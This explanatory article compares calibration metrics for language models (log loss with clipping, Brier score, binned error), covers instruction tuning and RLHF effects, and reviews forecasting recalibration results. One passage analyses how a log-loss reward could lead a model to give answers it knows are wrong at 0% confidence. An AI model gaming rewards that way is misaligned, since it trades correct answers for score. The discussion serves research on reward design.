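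Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, which limits the change. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.92 and has a log loss of 1.05, still well above the base model's.

Moore and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of 15 open models with up to 13 billion parameters, choosing the number of bins by the monotonic sweep. On multiple-choice questions, tuning made calibration significantly worse on many of their uncertainty measures. The probability of the chosen option was well calibrated for most models but very badly for all the tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models. On open-ended questions, tuning improved calibration on some measures.

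Many of these measures are entropies converted to a 0-to-1 scale, and there's no particular reason for the result to equal the chance of being right. A high calibration error may reflect the conversion rather than anything the model learned. This objection doesn't apply to the option probabilities, which are also the closest to what OpenAI measured in 2023.

In their smaller comparisons, with 200 questions per task, Matta and colleagues instead report that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced calibration error and made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The GPT-4 result is therefore a poor guide to how later training will affect another model, especially if the evaluator measures stated confidence.

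### Wrong answers at 100%

Scale tested several OpenAI models on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems that are now easy for them. o1 answered 96.4% correctly and tended to state 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error was only 4%, but a single wrong answer stated with 100% confidence makes the log loss infinite.

Evaluators avoid infinite log loss by clipping, which raises any probability below a small limit $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ and lowers any probability above $1 - \varepsilon$ to $1 - \varepsilon$. The choice of $\varepsilon$ can affect the score more than the choice of model does. In a set of 1,000 answers, ten wrong answers given with 100% confidence add 0.069 nats to the average log loss if $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$ and 0.345 nats if $\varepsilon = 10^{-15}$.

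Software defaults differ just as widely. In scikit-learn, the limit depends on the numerical precision of the predictions, so the ten answers add 0.16 nats in single precision and 0.36 nats in double precision. PyTorch's binary cross-entropy function caps each loss at 100, so the same answers add 1.0 nats.

Clipping can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two models are each wrong on 1% of questions, and one always assigns its answer a probability of 100% while the other always assigns 95%. The second model has a log loss of 0.081. The first model's log loss is lower (0.070) with a clipping limit of $10^{-3}$, but much higher (0.345) with a limit of $10^{-15}$. Log loss avoids the arbitrary choice of bins, but it depends on an arbitrary clipping limit when models assign probabilities of 100%.

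The choice of clipping limit causes fewer problems if the evaluator announces it beforehand. For example, the evaluator could tell models to state a confidence between 0.1% and 99.9%, which would make the limit part of the task. Otherwise, a report of log loss needs to give the limit and the number of wrong answers that reached it. A developer can also clip a model's forecasts before submitting them, as ordinary post-processing.

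Errors in the labels give forecasters a reason to do this. Paleka and colleagues analyse questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, where each recorded label is wrong with probability $\eta$. Clipping at

$$t = \frac{2\eta}{1+2\eta}$$

gives a lower expected log loss than reporting the true probabilities. With 2% of labels wrong, the best limit is 0.038. The gain is less than 0.001 nats because few of these questions have probabilities near 0 or 1. If every event had a true probability of 0.1%, the same rate of errors would make the honest forecast 0.044 nats worse than a forecast of 2.1%, which is how often the label says that the event happened.

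### The Brier score as an alternative

The Brier score needs no clipping because the penalty for a single forecast is at most 1. Ten wrong answers at 100% confidence among 1,000 add only 0.010 to the mean score. Label errors also do less harm than under log loss. Both scores reward forecasts of the recorded label rather than the true outcome, but in the example with 0.1% events, the honest forecaster loses only 0.0004 under the Brier score.

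The drawback of this protection is that the Brier score lacks the extra weight that log loss gives to gaps near 0 and 1. If an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.01%, the mistake adds only about 0.0001 to the expected Brier score but 0.036 nats to the expected log loss.

Paleka and colleagues describe a test in which half the questions are coin flips and half concern events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips, for a Brier score of about 0.125. Another gives only the base rate for the rare events but lowers the Brier score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, for an overall score of about 0.10. The second forecaster wins easily on Brier score but only narrowly on log loss, where it scores 0.338 against 0.347 if its coin-flip forecasts are all calibrated at 82% or 18%.

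Another advantage of log loss for language models is that the log-likelihood of an answer is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its tokens. Developers can therefore use the same quantity to train a model and to score whole answers. The Brier scores of the tokens don't add up to the Brier score of the answer.

For stated confidence, where answers at 100% are common and the labels may contain errors, the Brier score seems the safer main measure. Log loss is more useful when small probabilities matter and the labels are reliable. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, along with calibration.

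### Training and recalibrating with scoring rules

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) states that "The lower the NLL, the better the calibration of the model", where NLL is log loss. This is true when comparing one-to-one transformations of the same model's predictions by their KL calibration error, but it is not generally true when comparing different models. The distinction matters in recent work on training language models with proper scoring rules.

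In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) reward a model for a right answer and subtract the Brier score of its stated confidence. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $p$ as its confidence, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the expected reward is still highest for the answer most likely to be right.

Log loss can break this incentive because it has no upper limit. The expected reward would be $p - H(p)$, where $H$ is the entropy, which gives −0.19 at $p = 0.5$. A model could get 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. This would earn more than its best answer whenever that answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving log loss a smaller weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

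In forecasting, the model doesn't choose the event, so this problem doesn't arise. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to correct the forecasts of a larger one. The small model takes the question and the original forecast as input, and learns by minimising log loss on past outcomes. A second version also learns from the distribution of human forecasts.

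The test used 1,614 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket. In the table, AUC is the probability that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't. The last row is calculated from the paper's statement that 83% of the events didn't happen.

| Forecasts | Brier score | Binned error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, as stated | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.661 |
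| After Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-32B trained with log loss as the reward | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.677 |
| Corrected by the small model, outcomes only | 0.135 | 0.044 | 0.684 |
| Corrected by the small model, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.686 |
| Average human forecast | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.958 |
| Constant forecast of 17% | about 0.14 | 0 | 0.5 |

In Dai and colleagues' experiments, training or recalibrating with log loss lowered both the Brier score and the binned error. They don't report the test log loss, so we can't tell directly from the results whether likelihood and binned error improved together.

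They also don't show how much of the improvement in Brier score came from calibration. Platt scaling uses only the original forecast and leaves the AUC unchanged. The small model also takes the question as input, so the one-way rule for post-processing doesn't apply to it. It can separate events that had the same original forecast, and the higher AUC suggests that it did.

The last two rows give the human forecasts and a constant forecast for comparison. The human forecasts had less than half the Brier score of any model, but a higher binned error than several of them. The constant forecast had zero binned error and a better Brier score than the stated forecasts of all seven language models in the study.

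The improvements didn't always carry over to new data. On 3,208 questions from another platform, Kalshi, Platt scaling raised the Brier score of Qwen3-32B from 0.238 to 0.251 and its binned error from 0.097 to 0.148. The version trained with log loss as the reward did worse, at 0.258 and 0.159. The small model, using both outcomes and human forecasts, lowered the Brier score to 0.228 and the binned error to 0.059. A recalibration function fitted on one set of questions can worsen calibration on another, for instance if events happen more often there.

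For the smaller Qwen3-8B, Platt scaling left the Brier score on Kalshi at 0.258, while the binned error rose from 0.116 to 0.146. Because Platt scaling is one-to-one, the average squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies was also nearly unchanged. The average absolute gap may still have risen, or some of the increase in binned error may be noise.

OpenForecaster-8B, trained with accuracy and the Brier score as rewards, had a Brier score of 0.157 and a binned error of 0.084 on the main test, both worse than those of the 32-billion-parameter model trained with log loss. But the two models differed in size and were trained on different questions, so the comparison can't show which scoring rule is better for calibration.

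Forecasting results are also less certain than the number of questions suggests, because one event can decide many of them. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a series of coins. A hidden fair coin flip determines whether they all favour heads or all favour tails, and each coin lands on the favoured side with probability 2/3. A forecaster who doesn't know the result of the hidden flip should say 50%, for a log loss of 0.69. A forecaster who always gives heads a 2/3 chance will average about 0.64 if the coins favour heads and 0.87 if they favour tails. Saying 50% has the better expected score, but in a long series either this forecaster or a rival who bets on tails will almost certainly have the best log loss. More coins from the same series don't solve this problem, so an evaluator needs questions from several periods that don't depend on the same hidden event.
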